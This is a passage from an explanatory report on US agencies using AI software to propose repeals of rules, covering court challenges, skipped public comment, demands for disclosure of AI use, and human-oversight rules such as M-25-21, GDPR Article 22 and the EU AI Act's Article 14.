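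Records of how the agency used the software could also lead a court to overturn a repeal, as they did with the cancellation of the humanities grants. But Ascher (2026) notes in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that evidence of discrimination as blunt as the ChatGPT exchanges in that case is extremely rare. In an ordinary challenge to a rule, the agency compiles the record for the court and can usually leave out its internal deliberations, so the judge might never see, for example, a spreadsheet showing that one official approved 400 deletions in an hour.

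If a challenger obtained that spreadsheet, it might amount to the strong showing that courts require before they question officials. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is a partial precedent. In that case, the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census after internal records showed it was "contrived". But a hurried official may sincerely accept the reasons that software supplied, which is careless but not dishonest. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) himself described the argument that rubber-stamping is unlawful as "untested". Jones and Ünel suggest more modestly that evidence of AI use may sway a judge who already distrusts the agency's explanation.

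### When the public can't comment first

The tenants' lawyer in the notice example could stop a direct final rule with one good comment, but an interim final rule would remove the notice requirement before she could object. If HUD claims good cause and invites no comments, she has to sue, which costs far more than writing a letter.

In April 2025, the White House instructed agencies to use good cause to repeal rules that are unlawful on their face, which means skipping public comment as "unnecessary". If an AI flagged the rule, the claim that it is unlawful may be a mistake that a commenter would have caught. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) explains that agencies have traditionally repealed rules this way when they had no choice left, for example because a court had struck down the whole rule or Congress had vetoed it. A language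 model's flag still leaves the agency with a choice, even if an official has agreed with it.

Courts have generally treated good cause as an emergency procedure and interpreted it narrowly, but comments taken after a rule is issued may sometimes be enough. Hart-Curran and Kranz note that in 2020 the Supreme Court accepted an interim rule that contained everything a proposal would have, after the agency had answered comments and issued a final version.

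Hart-Curran and Kranz also cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that found agencies skipped notice and comment for about 31 per cent of final rules between 20 January and 31 July 2025. That is no higher than the rates the Government Accountability Office found for 2003 to 2010, though the two counts may not use the same method. The rate alone doesn't show that the administration is unusual. They are more concerned about which rules the administration changes without notice and comment, and on what grounds.

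One of those grounds could matter a great deal to HUD. The Act exempts rules about "loans, grants, benefits, or contracts" from notice and comment. In December 2025 the Department of Justice relied on this exemption to remove the parts of its civil rights regulations that covered discriminatory effects, without taking comments before or afterwards. It reasoned that the regulations applied to organisations receiving federal grants. Hart-Curran and Kranz doubt that the exemption is that broad, and had found no legal challenge to the rule by August 2026. Many housing rules also apply to people who receive federal money, so a similar reading could let HUD change them without public comment, unless another statute or HUD's own regulations required it.

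The health department has moved in the same direction. In March 2025 it dropped a 1971 policy of inviting comments on rules about grants and benefits, which the Act didn't require it to do.

At least one court has ruled against an agency for skipping public comment. In February 2026 the Department of Justice issued an interim final rule changing the procedures of the Board of Immigration Appeals. Under the rule, many people facing deportation would have lost their appeals as a matter of course. The department argued that it could skip comment because the rule concerned only internal procedure and foreign affairs. A federal judge in Washington disagreed and threw out the parts that should have gone through comment first. The government has appealed.

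Even a successful challenge may come late. A repeal without prior comment usually takes effect at once, so landlords could stop giving notice months before a judge ruled. A successful challenge might also protect fewer people. Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* reports that the administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the Act allows judges to cancel a rule for everyone. If the Court took the case and ruled that it does not, a tenant who won a lawsuit might regain protection only for herself.

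### The argument over disclosure

A commenter who doesn't know that software proposed a repeal has no reason to ask which statutes the software searched. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher encourages people to ask agencies such questions in their comments. When the government's personnel office proposed a rule on the status of federal employees, his organisation asked in its comment whether the office had used AI and, if so, which product and prompts it had used, what the output was, and how staff had checked and used it.

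Ascher bases this on court decisions that require agencies to disclose the "critical factual material" behind a proposal. He concedes that those decisions may not cover every use of AI. But he thinks an agency would probably have to give a reasoned reply to a comment arguing for disclosure, even if it refused. His approach takes almost no effort to try, though it does little good when the agency has skipped the comment period.

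Jones and Ünel want agencies to volunteer information about how they used AI and invite comments on it, including on the choice of model and how staff reviewed the output. They note that an executive order from Trump's first term already directs agencies to disclose relevant information about their AI use.

In *FAR from the APA*, published in Notice & Comment, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem explain that agencies usually buy AI under simplified rules for commercial products, which give the government few rights beyond those of other customers. An agency may therefore be unable to make the supplier reveal what it trained the model on. Without that information, the agency can't rule out that the model relied on something the law forbids. Goodwin and Salem recommend that agencies negotiate individual contracts for AI used in rulemaking, even though that takes longer.

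Training data might help explain a bias, but someone checking whether a statute requires a particular section would learn more from the prompt, the list of statutes and the written reasons. HUD could publish all three without Google's help, since DOGE wrote the prompt and the software fetched the statutes from a public website.

Officials have their own reasons to be open about using AI. At a panel in July 2026, Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO union federation's Tech Institute warned that relying too much on AI could bring closer scrutiny from judges instead of more repeals, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation, told the same audience that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort them by hand. Software does that job faster, and few people would expect an agency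 to disclose how it sorts comments. The case for disclosure is much stronger when software recommends the repeal or writes the reasons for it.

The Administrative Conference, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has begun studying how agencies handle comments. In October 2026 it asked the public to submit views by 28 December. Its notice mentions "algorithmic tools" but not artificial intelligence by name, according to National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input*. Agencies tend to follow the Conference's recommendations, though they don't have to.

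Advocacy groups have gone to court for records. Democracy Forward sued HUD and the State Department after they failed to answer its requests, which covered HUD's use of AI to propose repeals. The group had already obtained documents showing that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI to pick out guidance documents to withdraw. Student Defense, which represents students and borrowers, sued the Education Department in October 2025 over its alleged use of AI to review and answer comments on proposed rules (Student Defense, 2025). These lawsuits can produce documents but can't restore a repealed rule. Someone would have to use the documents in a second case, and by then the rule might have been gone for a year or more.

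### Rules that define human oversight

The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't specify how long an official must look at a recommendation or what information the official needs. Newer rules on AI and data come closer, but they were mostly written for decisions about particular people.

| Rule | When it applies | What it asks of the people involved | Does it cover flags for repeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
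| U.S. budget office memorandum M-25-21 | Safeguards due by April 2026 | Training for operators, and oversight with the ability to intervene | Only if the agency classes the tool as "high-impact" |
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation | Since May 2018 | Authority and competence to change the decision | No |
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | From 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Understanding of the system's limits, awareness of automation bias, and power to override it | Apparently not |

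M-25-21, issued in April 2025, is the only one of the three addressed to American agencies. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things like people's rights, safety or access to housing. An agency must then test the system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and arrange human oversight. HUD could reasonably put a tool like SweetREX in this category, since deleting a housing rule may affect thousands of tenants. But a flagged rule goes through a reviewer and then a rulemaking before it is repealed, so HUD could also argue that the flag isn't a principal basis for any decision.

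Agencies initially make that judgement themselves. According to Mondaq's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plans to use software to find "substantive material" in comments on its proposed rules and doesn't count this as high-impact. The EPA takes the same view of a tool that ranks scientific papers for a review of air quality standards. The memorandum is also a White House instruction to agencies, so a tenant would struggle to enforce it in court.

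Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. In their 2018 guidance, European data protection authorities wrote that a decision falls outside this rule only if human oversight is meaningful and not "just a token gesture". They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender makes the final choice.

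Many of HUD's AGREE entries might count as automated by that standard, but Article 22 doesn't govern HUD's rulemaking. It protects individuals against decisions about themselves. A repeal applies to everyone the rule covers, and software can recommend it without using anyone's personal data. A European ministry could therefore repeal a thousand rules on software's advice without triggering Article 22.

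Article 14 is the only one of the three provisions whose oversight requirement explicitly covers automation bias. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, ignore it or stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which resembles double review of serious flags. Most of these duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect that July.

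The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judges research and interpret the law and apply it to the facts of a case, but not AI that helps officials decide which laws to keep. Article 14 would therefore apply to a European court using such software to apply one housing rule to one tenant, but probably not to a ministry using it to choose a thousand housing rules for repeal.
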